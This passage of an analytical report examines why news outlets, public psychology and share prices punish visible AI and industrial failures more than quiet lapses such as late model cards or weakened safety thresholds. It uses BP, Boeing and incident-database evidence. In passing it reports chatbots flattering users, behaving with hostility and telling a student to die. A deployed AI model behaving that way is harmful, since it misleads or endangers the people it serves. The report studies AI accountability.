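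Politics also affects which failures outlets cover. Right-leaning American outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36% of their articles, compared with 25% for left-leaning ones, and their examples included Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers. This fits one of Galtung and Ruge's factors, which is how well an event matches what people already expect or want to find. Gemini's pictures suited outlets that had long accused technology companies of left-wing bias, while a late model card is less readily useful to any political camp.

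AI also gets some of its bad press because news coverage is generally negative. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports that North American coverage of AI is more cautionary than coverage elsewhere, but that much of the difference disappears after adjusting for how negative the region's news is overall.

#### Which companies get covered

A few companies and people dominate the coverage. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-monitoring firm Carma, analyzes 12,000 articles from 2025. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of individual companies and Anthropic only 4%. Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Elon Musk 27%. A lapse at OpenAI or xAI is therefore more likely to make the news than the same lapse at a company with a less famous boss. The figures predate Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, and Anthropic's share must have been higher in 2026.

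How much coverage follows companies' own announcements is less certain. The clearest figure dates from 2018 and covers only Britain, where J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the Reuters Institute at Oxford found that nearly 60% of news articles about AI concerned the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. More recently, Barakat concluded from a case study of the *New York Times* that its AI stories repeatedly focused on news about technology companies and neglected voices from outside the industry. If that is typical, developers have a lot of influence over when reporters write about them. Reporters can easily overlook a missing safety report at a model launch, which is a planned event with demonstrations and interviews.

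### Why incident databases cannot settle the question

It would be useful to compare the news with an independent record of what went wrong, but incident databases don't provide one, because their editors and software find most incidents in the news. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, for example, collects incidents and hazards automatically from news articles, and listed about 18,489 of them in October 2026.

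*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four stages that a harm must pass through to enter a public database. Someone has to detect it, recognise AI as the cause, and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report. The biases at each stage multiply. Suppose a shocking chatbot answer has a 90% chance of passing each stage and a slow, diffuse harm has a 30% chance. Their chances of being recorded are

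0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 and 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008

A threefold disadvantage at each stage becomes an 81-fold disadvantage overall. The percentages are invented, but the framework's example of an incident very likely to be recorded is an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral.

Incident databases exclude some harms almost by definition. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that two major databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires the event to be "sudden". Galtung and Ruge's frequency factor describes the same obstacle in news selection, so a harm that builds up gradually faces it twice. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, probably undercounts emotional dependence on chatbots for this reason. A late safety report usually won't appear in such a database, because it has not harmed anyone.

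The number of articles attached to an incident in the AI Incident Database is an unreliable measure of attention. Richards and colleagues learned that a single prolific volunteer often adds many of the articles about an incident. One volunteer said they stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time.

Famous companies are also overrepresented in the database. Allmendinger and colleagues report that OpenAI has more recorded incidents than any company that files with American securities regulators except Alphabet. That could reflect how many people use ChatGPT, how often it fails or how closely reporters watch it, and the database cannot separate the three.

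Trends over time are just as difficult to read. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. If stories about incidents double while all AI stories triple, the incidents' share falls by a third without AI becoming any safer. The monitor's categories are also very broad. Its entries for 19 October 2026 included a hacker who used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites and a fake picture of a five-legged bear that set off an emergency alert in Romania.

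*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, identifies two opposite errors in the AI Incident Database. Growing interest in AI brings in more reports, while failures that have become routine get less coverage and stop being recorded. The paper suggests that the second error is probably much larger. If so, familiar kinds of failure may be increasing while fewer of them are recorded, which would be an example of the issue-attention cycle.

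Companies' own figures don't depend on press coverage, but they have a different flaw. For example, the number of accounts that Anthropic bans depends on how hard it looks for abuse. Databases can show that a type of failure exists and help researchers study how companies respond to publicity. But they can't show that the press covers the most serious failures, because a serious failure that the press missed would probably be missing from the database too.

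### Specialist outlets and social media

Specialist reporters do cover documents, as TechCrunch and *Fortune* did when Google's model card was missing. Galtung and Ruge wrote that weeklies, quarterlies and yearbooks partly make up for the trends that daily papers miss. News values therefore affect how many people hear about a broken commitment more than whether anyone does. A small audience can be enough to punish a developer if it includes regulators, business customers or the developer's own staff, but it is much less useful if punishment depends on millions of users or voters. So models of the media as a check on developers have to specify the audience.

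Heavy coverage may not harm a company. Stories about Bing's hostile chatbot got people thinking about Bing, and some of them may have decided to try it. Agenda-setting explains why politicians take up an issue better than it explains why customers leave, because politicians have a reason to respond to whatever voters are thinking about.

Social media let people get around editors altogether. Complaints about Gemini's pictures and ChatGPT's flattery spread through users' own posts, and anyone can post a comparison of two versions of a safety framework. But users seem to be at least as fond of entertainment and surprise as editors are. Harcup and O'Neill also examined 25 of the British news stories that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2014:

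| News value | Newspaper lead stories | Most-shared stories |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 47% | 68% |
| Surprise | 49% | 64% |
| Bad news | 62% | 56% |
| Powerful people or institutions | 30% | 12% |

The revised threshold clearly met only one criterion, the involvement of a powerful company, and that criterion counted for less online than in print. The sample was only twenty-five stories, all from news organisations, so editors had already approved them. *Investigating evaluation and news values in news items* analysed the language of widely shared news and found that elite people and organisations were still important, along with the unexpected and the negative.

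One of the most-tweeted stories was an infographic about Palestinian children killed by Israeli forces. It was not about a single event, which would normally make it less newsworthy, but it showed a long series of deaths at a glance.

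## Why do people judge safety by outcomes and victims?

News values help explain which AI failures people hear about, but not how harshly they judge the company. Psychologists have found several habits of judgment that would make people angrier about an injury than about a skipped safety test. They have also found that people fear unfamiliar technologies that could cause a catastrophe, which should make people very alarmed when a company weakens a risk commitment.

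### Bad decisions and bad luck

People tend to think worse of a decision if it turns out badly, even when the decision-maker could not have known that it would. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 American undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

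Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect the ratings. Seven said no, but they still gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well.

The result came from only twenty students, but it has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The ratings for success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect.

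A company's reputation depends on whether people trust its next decision, and another of Baron and Hershey's experiments comes closer to testing that kind of trust. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other, the "mystery deck". In some versions, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. Switching was therefore a better choice for the classmate who lost than for the one who won.

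The students still trusted a winning classmate more. Among the 29 who read that the classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. Among the 29 who read about two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

If people judge AI companies this way, a developer that rushes its safety tests will keep its reputation as long as nothing goes wrong. The rushed testing of GPT-4o, for example, did little harm to OpenAI's reputation until a dead teenager's parents cited it in their lawsuit. Some of that delay is legal, since people generally need an injury before they can sue.

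Outcome bias also makes lucky people look careful. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or had a near miss, in which chance helped prevent failure. The manager with the near miss got ratings similar to the successful manager's, and both were rated higher than the one who failed.

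In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise.

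Google's late model card shows how hard it is to apply this to AI. Given the test results Google eventually published, the weeks without a card were probably not a near miss. But three weeks without an incident would have looked just as reassuring if the model had been dangerous.

### Does a victim need a name?

Visible product harms often have a victim whom people can name or picture. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested whether people give more to such a victim. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for an unrelated survey, then invited them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. Others read statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa. Those who saw Rokia gave an average of $2.83, compared with $1.17 from those who read the statistics.

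Other participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Their gifts averaged only $1.36 for Rokia and still $1.26 for the statistical victims. Telling people that they overreact to individual cases may therefore make them care less about those cases without making them care more about anyone else.

Later research casts serious doubt on the identified victim effect. Maier and colleagues tried to replicate it in 2024 and found no difference, according to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) tested a similar claim with 2,003 Americans, who were no more willing to help one identified victim than one unidentified victim. The psychologist Gilad Feldman, who worked on both replications,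 points out that a 2016 review of 41 results found only a weak correlation of 0.05. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced it to 0.002.

The evidence about blame is also mixed. Small and Loewenstein found in 2005 that people were angrier at identifiable wrongdoers. But *Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment* notes that other experiments have found effects in both directions, and proposes that victims punish identifiable offenders more, while bystanders punish them less. Most people who read about an AI failure are bystanders, so they might even react less harshly when they can identify a famous chief executive as the offender.

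People may react strongly to chatbot deaths because they care a great deal about harm to children, whether or not they know who the children are. Meta's rules on "romantic or sensual" chats with children caused an uproar even though no child was named, so the reaction to the deaths may not depend on the victims having names and faces.

### Prevention and relief

Elections offer a test outside the laboratory. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares American disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. On average, doubling relief added about half a percentage point to the party's vote share. Voters did not reward the party for spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevents about $15 of future damage.

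If preparedness spending has no effect on votes, a government can cut it without losing any. A developer may likewise be able to cut safety testing without losing public support. Google's quick withdrawal of Gemini's pictures was visible to everyone, as disaster relief is. Better tests before the launch might have prevented the embarrassment, but nobody would have praised Google for preventing it.

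The election results do not show why voters ignored preparedness. Voters may not value it, or they may never have heard about it. The difference matters for AI because publicity could help if people are unaware, but would do much less if they don't care.

### Fear of unfamiliar technologies

None of this explains why people are so afraid of some technologies that have killed very few people. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviewed surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new and how controllable they seemed. The ratings fell along two main dimensions, dread and unknown risk. Hazards high in dread seem uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic, and their risks and benefits seem to fall on different people. Hazards high in unknown risk are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored near the extreme on both. Members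 of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

An accident can also alarm people because of what it suggests about the future, which Slovic called its *signal value*. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider concern, because people understand trains and do not expect the next crash to be far worse. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, but people took it as a warning of worse to come. It led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power.

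*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) added that social and cultural processes can strengthen people's reactions, so a risk experts consider minor can have large economic effects. Gemini's pictures may have had this kind of signal value for investors who already feared Google was falling behind.

The following table applies the five findings to three kinds of failure, assuming that people have heard about each one.

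| | Offensive output | Late model card | Lowered capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome bias | Harsh judgment, since something has gone wrong | Mild, unless the model then hurts someone | Mild until there is a disaster, then very harsh |
| Near misses | Mild if the output could have hurt someone but did not | Each quiet week is reassuring | Each uneventful release is reassuring |
| Identifiable victims | Harsh if the victim has a name, though the evidence is weak | No added anger | No added anger |
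| Prevention and relief | Credit for a quick fix | Little penalty | Little penalty |
| Dread and signal value | Alarm if it suggests that the company cannot control its AI | Alarm if the company seems to be hiding something | Strong alarm, because the threshold concerns a catastrophe |

The predictions conflict most over the lowered threshold. Severe AI risks have nearly every quality that Slovic associated with fear, since they are new, hard to control and potentially catastrophic, and they threaten people who never agreed to them. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* adds that people fear a risk more when it is hard to understand. Hardly anyone outside the field reacted when Anthropic redefined its threshold for AI and biological weapons in May 2026, although both sources imply that such a change should frighten people.

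One possible reason is that people dread the hazard itself, while a threshold is only a rule about when to guard against it. Someone can fear nuclear power without reading a reactor's operating licence. Signal value, meaning how strongly something warns people of further risk, also usually depends on an event such as an accident, and editing a document sends a weaker signal.

Dread may also lead people to demand action from governments more than from companies. Slovic reported that the more people dread a hazard, the more strictly they want it regulated. If this holds for AI, the public would fear it and want laws, but would not notice when a particular company breaks a promise.

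### What people worry about

Opinion polls published in 2025 fit that description fairly well. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, found that 66% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 56% about job losses. Among the AI experts Pew also surveyed, 70% were that concerned about inaccurate information but only 25% about job losses. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% of Americans worried that people would use AI to stir up political chaos.

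Many people worry about catastrophe too. YouGov found in 2025 that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, reported that 64% opposed building superhuman AI, either until it was proven safe or permanently. These polls predate the surge of attention to AI risk in September 2026, so the figures may well be higher now.

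People may think about extinction only when a pollster asks about it. Pew reduced this problem in June 2025 by asking people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, from 27%, was that AI would weaken human abilities and relationships. Extinction may therefore worry many people without being their main concern. But one worry need not displace another. In experiments, warnings about extinction did not make people care less about present harms.

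Americans also support the kind of precautions that safety frameworks are supposed to provide. In spring 2025 Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% chose independent experts. Indifference to safety is therefore an unlikely explanation for why the public ignores broken risk commitments.

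Lack of awareness is a better explanation, but these polls do not measure it directly, because the pollsters did not ask whether people had heard of any company's safety framework. Pew found in June 2025 that 47% of Americans had heard or read a lot about AI. The share who could name a safety framework, let alone describe a capability threshold, must be far smaller.

Low trust may also matter. In Pew's earlier survey, 59% of the public had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. If people already expect companies to break their promises, hearing about a broken one will not change their opinion much. Researchers could separate these explanations by describing a real breach in plain language to a random half of a sample, then asking everyone what they think of the company. A big difference between the halves would suggest lack of awareness, and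 a small one would suggest low trust or indifference.

### When judging by outcomes makes sense

People have good reasons to judge companies partly by results. Baron and Hershey designed their experiments so that the students knew everything the decision-maker knew, but the public never has all the information an AI company has. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is useful evidence when people have little other information, especially when decision-makers have a motive to deceive the people judging them.

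Suppose that one developer in five is careless. A careless developer has a 10% chance of a visible accident each year, and a careful one has a 2% chance. If a developer has an accident, the probability that it is careless rises from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 56%

An accident is strong evidence of carelessness, but a year without one lowers the probability of carelessness only to about 19%. People who find near misses reassuring are therefore giving too much weight to a record without accidents.

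A record without catastrophes is almost no evidence that a developer is careful. If a careless developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 1 in 5,000 chance, a year without a catastrophe lowers the probability that a developer is careless only from 20% to 19.99%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late to prevent the harm.

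A late model card could be as strong a sign of carelessness as an accident, but only while developers have no reason to manipulate when they publish. If half of careless developers published late and only a tenth of careful ones did, a late card would also raise the probability that a developer is careless to 56%. Once audiences began to punish late cards, however, a careless company could publish a thin one on time without testing its models any better, so publishing on time would no longer be evidence of care.

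Accidents are harder to manipulate than documents. A company can deny that its product caused an injury or keep quiet about one, but it cannot prevent injuries just by writing a better document.

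## Why do markets punish accidents but not the decline in safety that comes before them?

At BP and Boeing, share prices held up despite warnings and fell heavily only after a second disaster. Yet investors ought to notice danger sooner than the public does, because they have money at stake, pay analysts to read dull documents, and can sell as soon as they change their minds. If they sold shares in companies whose safety was getting worse, a careless developer would lose money before it hurt anyone.

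### BP from Texas City to Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Two months earlier, consultants who surveyed the refinery's workers had told managers that an exceptional number were afraid of dying on the job. Investors could not read that survey, but the warnings of the next five years were public:

- **March 2006:** A corroded BP pipeline in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil.
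- **January 2007:** A panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, found serious weaknesses in how all five of BP's American refineries prevented fires, explosions and leaks.
- **March 2007:** Federal investigators blamed the Texas City explosion on failures at every level of the company, including cost-cutting.
- **October 2009:** The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, proposed a record fine of $87 million because BP had not fixed hazards at Texas City.

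BP's New York shares cost about $62 soon after the explosion and $60 on 20 April 2010, while the S&P 500 rose by only about 3%. BP did worse than its rivals Exxon Mobil and Chevron, so investors may have discounted its shares over safety concerns, but BP also had other problems.

That night the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked oil for 87 days. By the end of April, BP had lost about $25 billion, or 12%, of its market value. Laguna and Capelle-Blancard (2010), in *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?*, estimated an abnormal loss of about 6% over one week. Most of the fall came after 28 April, when President Obama made it clear that BP would have to pay for the clean-up. Because this was a week after the explosion and the deaths, investors seem to have been reacting mainly to the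 expected cost of the clean-up.

BP's shares fell to $27 in late June and ended the year at $44, which left the company worth roughly $51 billion less than before the explosion. *Penalties for industrial accidents* (McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash, 2022) reports that BP eventually paid more than $60 billion in fines, settlements and other costs. The comparison ignores tax and movements in the wider market, but the two sums are close enough to suggest that legal costs explain most of the loss.

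BP's reputation took much longer to recover. McGuire and colleagues compared BP with a weighted mix of brands that had resembled it before the spill. On a scale from −100 to 100, BP's reputation fell about 50 points behind the mix. It closed almost half of that gap within 18 months, but was still about 15 points behind at the end of 2017.

McGuire and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on BP's share returns beyond the first few months, but this is not strong evidence of a recovery. By 2017 BP's shares had only returned to their 2007 level, while a mix of similar companies had grown by roughly 200%. The gap was not significant because about a fifth of the companies in the mix had diverged at least as far from their own comparisons.

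BP's record at its refineries was also an imperfect guide to the safety of its wells. *Conflicts*, an article on oil exploration and water, recounts that a presidential commission blamed cost-cutting decisions by BP and two contractors but called the root causes "systemic". Seven months before the explosion, BP wrote to the offshore regulator opposing stricter rules and arguing that the existing voluntary system was adequate.

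### Boeing's 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157. In both cases bad sensor data had triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

People at Boeing had been worried for years. In November 2016 the MAX's chief technical pilot told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator. In June 2018 a manager at the factory wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, or one every two or three years. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

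Investors learned about all of this only in late 2019. But they knew about the first crash, and in mid-November 2018 newspapers reported that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. Boeing's shares fell 6.6% on the day of the crash, partly because of news about tariffs on China, and recovered within two weeks. On 1 March 2019, after Boeing had reported record revenue, the shares closed at a record $441.

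In the two trading days after the second crash the shares fell 11.2% while the S&P 500 rose 1.8%:

AR = −11.2% − 1.8% = −13.0%

The first crash could have been bad luck or a pilot's mistake, but a second within five months suggested the plane was at fault, and regulators began grounding it the next day.

| | BP | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| First accident | Texas City, 23 March 2005 | Lion Air, 29 October 2018 |
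| Share price soon afterwards | About $62 | $336 |
| Last price before the second accident | $60 | $423 |
| Price after the second accident | $27 after two months | $375 after two trading days |

Later events show that Boeing's investors could react to evidence of bad conduct. The shares fell 6.8% on the day in October 2019 when the pilot's messages became public. Regulators were then deciding when the MAX could fly again, and the messages made a longer grounding more likely. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in mid-air, and the shares fell 8% on the next trading day even though nobody had died. Research on near misses would predict a milder reaction, but by then investors knew how much a faulty plane could cost Boeing.

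BP and Boeing are also famous because disaster followed the warnings. Companies that ignore warnings without a disaster seldom become case studies, so we can't judge from these two disasters how reliable such warnings are.

### How much should a warning move a share price?

Even investors who took every warning seriously might have sold very few shares. The fair reaction to a warning is roughly

fall in value = rise in the chance of an accident × cost of the accident to the company

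Suppose BP's safety reports had persuaded investors that the chance of a $60 billion accident in the coming year was one percentage point higher than they had thought. That would have added $600 million to BP's expected costs, or 0.3% of the $189 billion BP was worth before the spill. Shares in a company like BP often move more than 1% in an ordinary day, so nobody could have distinguished the effect from normal price changes. If the extra danger lasted ten years, the total would be about 3%, but investors would probably learn of it gradually, from many separate reports.

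A steady share price before an accident therefore does not prove that investors ignored the danger. But the result for the company's managers is much the same, because they save money on maintenance or testing immediately, while the market's penalty is too small to notice unless there is an accident.

The formula also uses the cost to the company, which can be far lower than the harm. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose an AI developer worth $1 trillion skips a test, which raises the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. The expected harm is $10 billion, but shareholders' expected loss is at most $1 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value. Investors have a financial reason to care about a smaller fraction of the harm as the catastrophe gets worse.

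### What accidents and violations usually cost

*How does the stock market respond to chemical disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) provides the best evidence on ordinary industrial accidents. It covers 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries around the world between 1990 and 2005. Half killed or seriously injured someone, and a quarter released toxic chemicals. The companies lost an average of 1.3% of their market value over the next two days.

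Companies lost more when their accidents were more serious. Each death or serious injury was associated with an extra loss of $164 million, and a toxic release with an extra loss of about $1 billion. Investors also seem to have underestimated the cost of pollution at first, because six months later companies whose accidents had released toxic chemicals had an additional abnormal loss of about 12%.

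Companies with bad environmental and safety records lost more market value than others after an explosion. Investors may have seen the accident as confirmation that the company was careless, or expected courts and regulators to be harsher with a repeat offender. Either way, a poor record can lower a company's market value, but perhaps only after an accident.

These losses combine legal costs with reputational damage. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, tried to separate the two for companies that broke American environmental law. They collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured each company's abnormal return over two days around the first press report, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. They then compared the losses with the fines, which they could find for 148 cases.

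The companies lost a statistically significant amount of market value, but the loss was about the same size as their legal penalties. Companies that faced larger legal penalties also lost more value. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that the losses came mostly from legal penalties and that reputational damage added little. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result. When they repeated the analysis with newer cases, they found smaller market losses and still no significant reputational penalty on average.

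Salience does not easily explain this. Pollution can be visible and frightening, and some of these violations must have made striking news stories. If bad publicity were enough to cause a reputational sanction, the companies should have lost more than their fines.

### Does it matter who was harmed?

The British study of financial misconduct, in which reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, seems to contradict the American one. The results probably differ because the victims were different. People who live near a polluted river may hate the company that polluted it, but most of them do no business with it that they could withdraw.

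Armour and colleagues tested this directly by dividing their 40 announcements according to who had suffered. In 26 cases the victims were customers or investors. Ten of these involved mis-selling financial products, and six involved telling shareholders important news too late. In the other 14 cases the harm fell on third parties, for example because a firm had neglected checks against money laundering or had manipulated the market. The abnormal returns over three days were very different:

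| Who was harmed | Cases | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% |

The second figure is not significantly different from zero, but it is based on only fourteen cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.1% to +2.6%, so the average loss for wronging third parties could still be 1% or 2%. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, which is better evidence that the victim's relation to the firm matters.

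The victim's relation to the firm is a rival to salience because the two predict different things. These examples show how they can vary independently:

| | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid failure | The 737 MAX crashes | Oil on the Gulf coast, Grok's sexualised images |
| Dull failure | Late news to shareholders | Missed money-laundering checks, a broken risk commitment |

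If salience determines how much a failure costs a company, failures in the top row should cost more than those in the bottom row. If the victim's relation to the firm determines it, failures in the left column should cost more than those in the right. Almost all the British cases belong in the bottom row, since few people would share a screenshot of a regulator's notice, and within that row the cost differed greatly between the columns. Some of the customer cases may still have had more press coverage than the others, so the study does not hold salience perfectly constant.

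The six cases of late news to shareholders are especially relevant to AI, because telling investors about a company's finances too late is much the same offence as publishing a safety report too late. Armour and colleagues did not report a separate result for these six cases, but the cases belong to the group that markets punished. If investors needed model cards to value a company, markets might punish a late card too.

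BP's shareholders suffered an enormous loss after the spill, even though most of the people harmed were third parties, because American law let the government and local businesses demand money from the company. Shareholders in AI developers could face similar losses if courts or regulators made the developers pay for harm to third parties. In a summary of their research, Armour and colleagues argue that fines should be much higher when the victims are third parties, because the company suffers no reputational loss on top of the fine.

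### Publicity, severity and money

*Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026), a much larger study, tests both publicity and severity. It covers 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance failures at 2,309 listed American companies between 2007 and 2020. A data company, RepRisk, had rated each item from 1 to 3 for the severity of the incident and for "reach", the influence of the news source. The study also classed incidents as financially material if they concerned an issue likely to affect profits in the company's industry.

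The average abnormal return was tiny, at −0.08% over three days and −0.12% over seven. The average company was worth about $75 billion, though, so even 0.12% came to almost $90 million. The three features had different effects:

| Type of incident | Abnormal return over three days | Abnormal return over seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Less influential source | −0.004% | −0.03% |
| More influential source | −0.14% | −0.19% |
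| Less severe | −0.05% | −0.13% |
| More severe | −0.13% | −0.11% |
| Not financially material | −0.06% | −0.07% |
| Financially material | −0.11% | −0.20% |

Muktadir-Al-Mukit concludes that publicity, severity and materiality all increase the penalty. The three-day figures support this, but over seven days the more severe incidents cost companies no more than the less severe ones, while the gaps for publicity and materiality remained. Investors may have overreacted to severe incidents at first, or the seven-day figures may be noisier.

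Among these market studies, the best support for salience is that share prices hardly moved when only minor outlets reported a failure. Salience is not the only possible explanation, because influential newspapers choose important stories, and their choices may have been a more accurate guide to importance than RepRisk's ratings.

Other results fit the explanation based on who was harmed. Fraud, which often hurts investors, had one of the largest effects, at −0.70% over seven days. Purely environmental incidents had no significant effect on average, though severe ones did. The study rates severity by an incident's actual consequences, so a company that had greatly increased the chance of a disaster without yet causing one would probably get a low rating. The study therefore cannot show how investors react to risk alone.

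Publicity can even help a company after an accident. In *Unexpected Media Coverage and Stock Market Outcomes*, Laguna (2009) studied press coverage of chemical explosions over the same years as the study of 64 accidents. Worse accidents got more coverage. But a 2011 summary of the research reports that among accidents with the same casualties and pollution, each additional article was associated with a smaller fall in the share price. Falls were larger when the available information was vague.

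These findings are compatible if news coverage can both alert investors to a problem and reduce their uncertainty about it. Investors may never hear about a minor scandal unless a major newspaper covers it. They soon hear about an explosion anyway, so further articles mostly add details, and investors who know the details no longer have to assume the worst. A developer that hides its test results after an accident might therefore lose more than one that publishes them.

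### What companies tell investors about AI harms

There are too few listed AI developers and too few major AI accidents for a study like the one on chemical plants, and the existing share-price studies of AI incidents are small or indirect. The company filings that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to AI incidents offer another kind of evidence. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so if harm to outsiders regularly led to financial losses for AI companies, they ought to mention it in their filings.

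The researchers started with 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used AI models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and checked samples against a human's decisions. They could match 1,901 incidents to a company that had filed reports both before and after the incident. An incident counted as disclosed if the company had warned about that type of risk in either period, or had reported the incident itself.

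Two Alphabet incidents from November 2024 show how this worked. In one, Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned about that type of harm in its filings, so the incident counted as disclosed. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of harm in its filings before or after the incident.

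The contrast was similar across the whole sample. Companies disclosed the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors, unreliable performance and security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society (four incidents out of 169). These harms consisted of disinformation and surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power. The figures fall to 62% and 1% if only disclosures made before the incident count.

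Chance probably doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year, the share of incidents with an advance warning about that type of risk was 54% for system failures and 29% for harms to society. The gap also appeared within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had warned about the type of risk in 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society.

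Discrimination and privacy incidents fall in between. Companies disclosed fewer than half of them, but far more than 2%, and the victims are often identifiable people who can complain, sue or stop using the product. In the broad category that covers AI safety and system failures, companies named only themselves as possible victims in the relevant passages for 245 of 383 disclosed incidents.

This fits the idea that companies pay attention to people who can hurt them financially, but a company may disclose a risk that never costs it anything. After American regulators issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to list cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, so the warnings became less useful for predicting breaches. A very large company may also leave out a risk that does cost it money, because an incident that would ruin a small firm may be too minor for it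 to mention. Apple had warned in advance about the type of risk involved in only 12 of its 72 incidents, and Amazon in 8 of 150.

The researchers had no data on costs, so they could not tell whether companies left out harms to society because these cost them nothing or because the companies failed to disclose the cost. They think the first explanation is more likely. Linking the same incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices, as they propose, would help settle the question.

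The 2% should not be applied to the dangers that safety frameworks cover. Cyberattacks and weapons, which those frameworks address, were among the risks that companies disclosed most often, perhaps because a cyberattack can hit the company itself. The sample also included only companies that file with American securities regulators, which excluded OpenAI. Incident databases seldom include broken risk commitments, so the study does not directly test how investors treat them.

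### When companies pay before a disaster

Some companies have faced pressure over poor safety before a disaster, usually because a government forced disclosure. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Congress responded with a law that required listed mining companies to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports. The government already published the same records online, so investors could have looked them up without the law.

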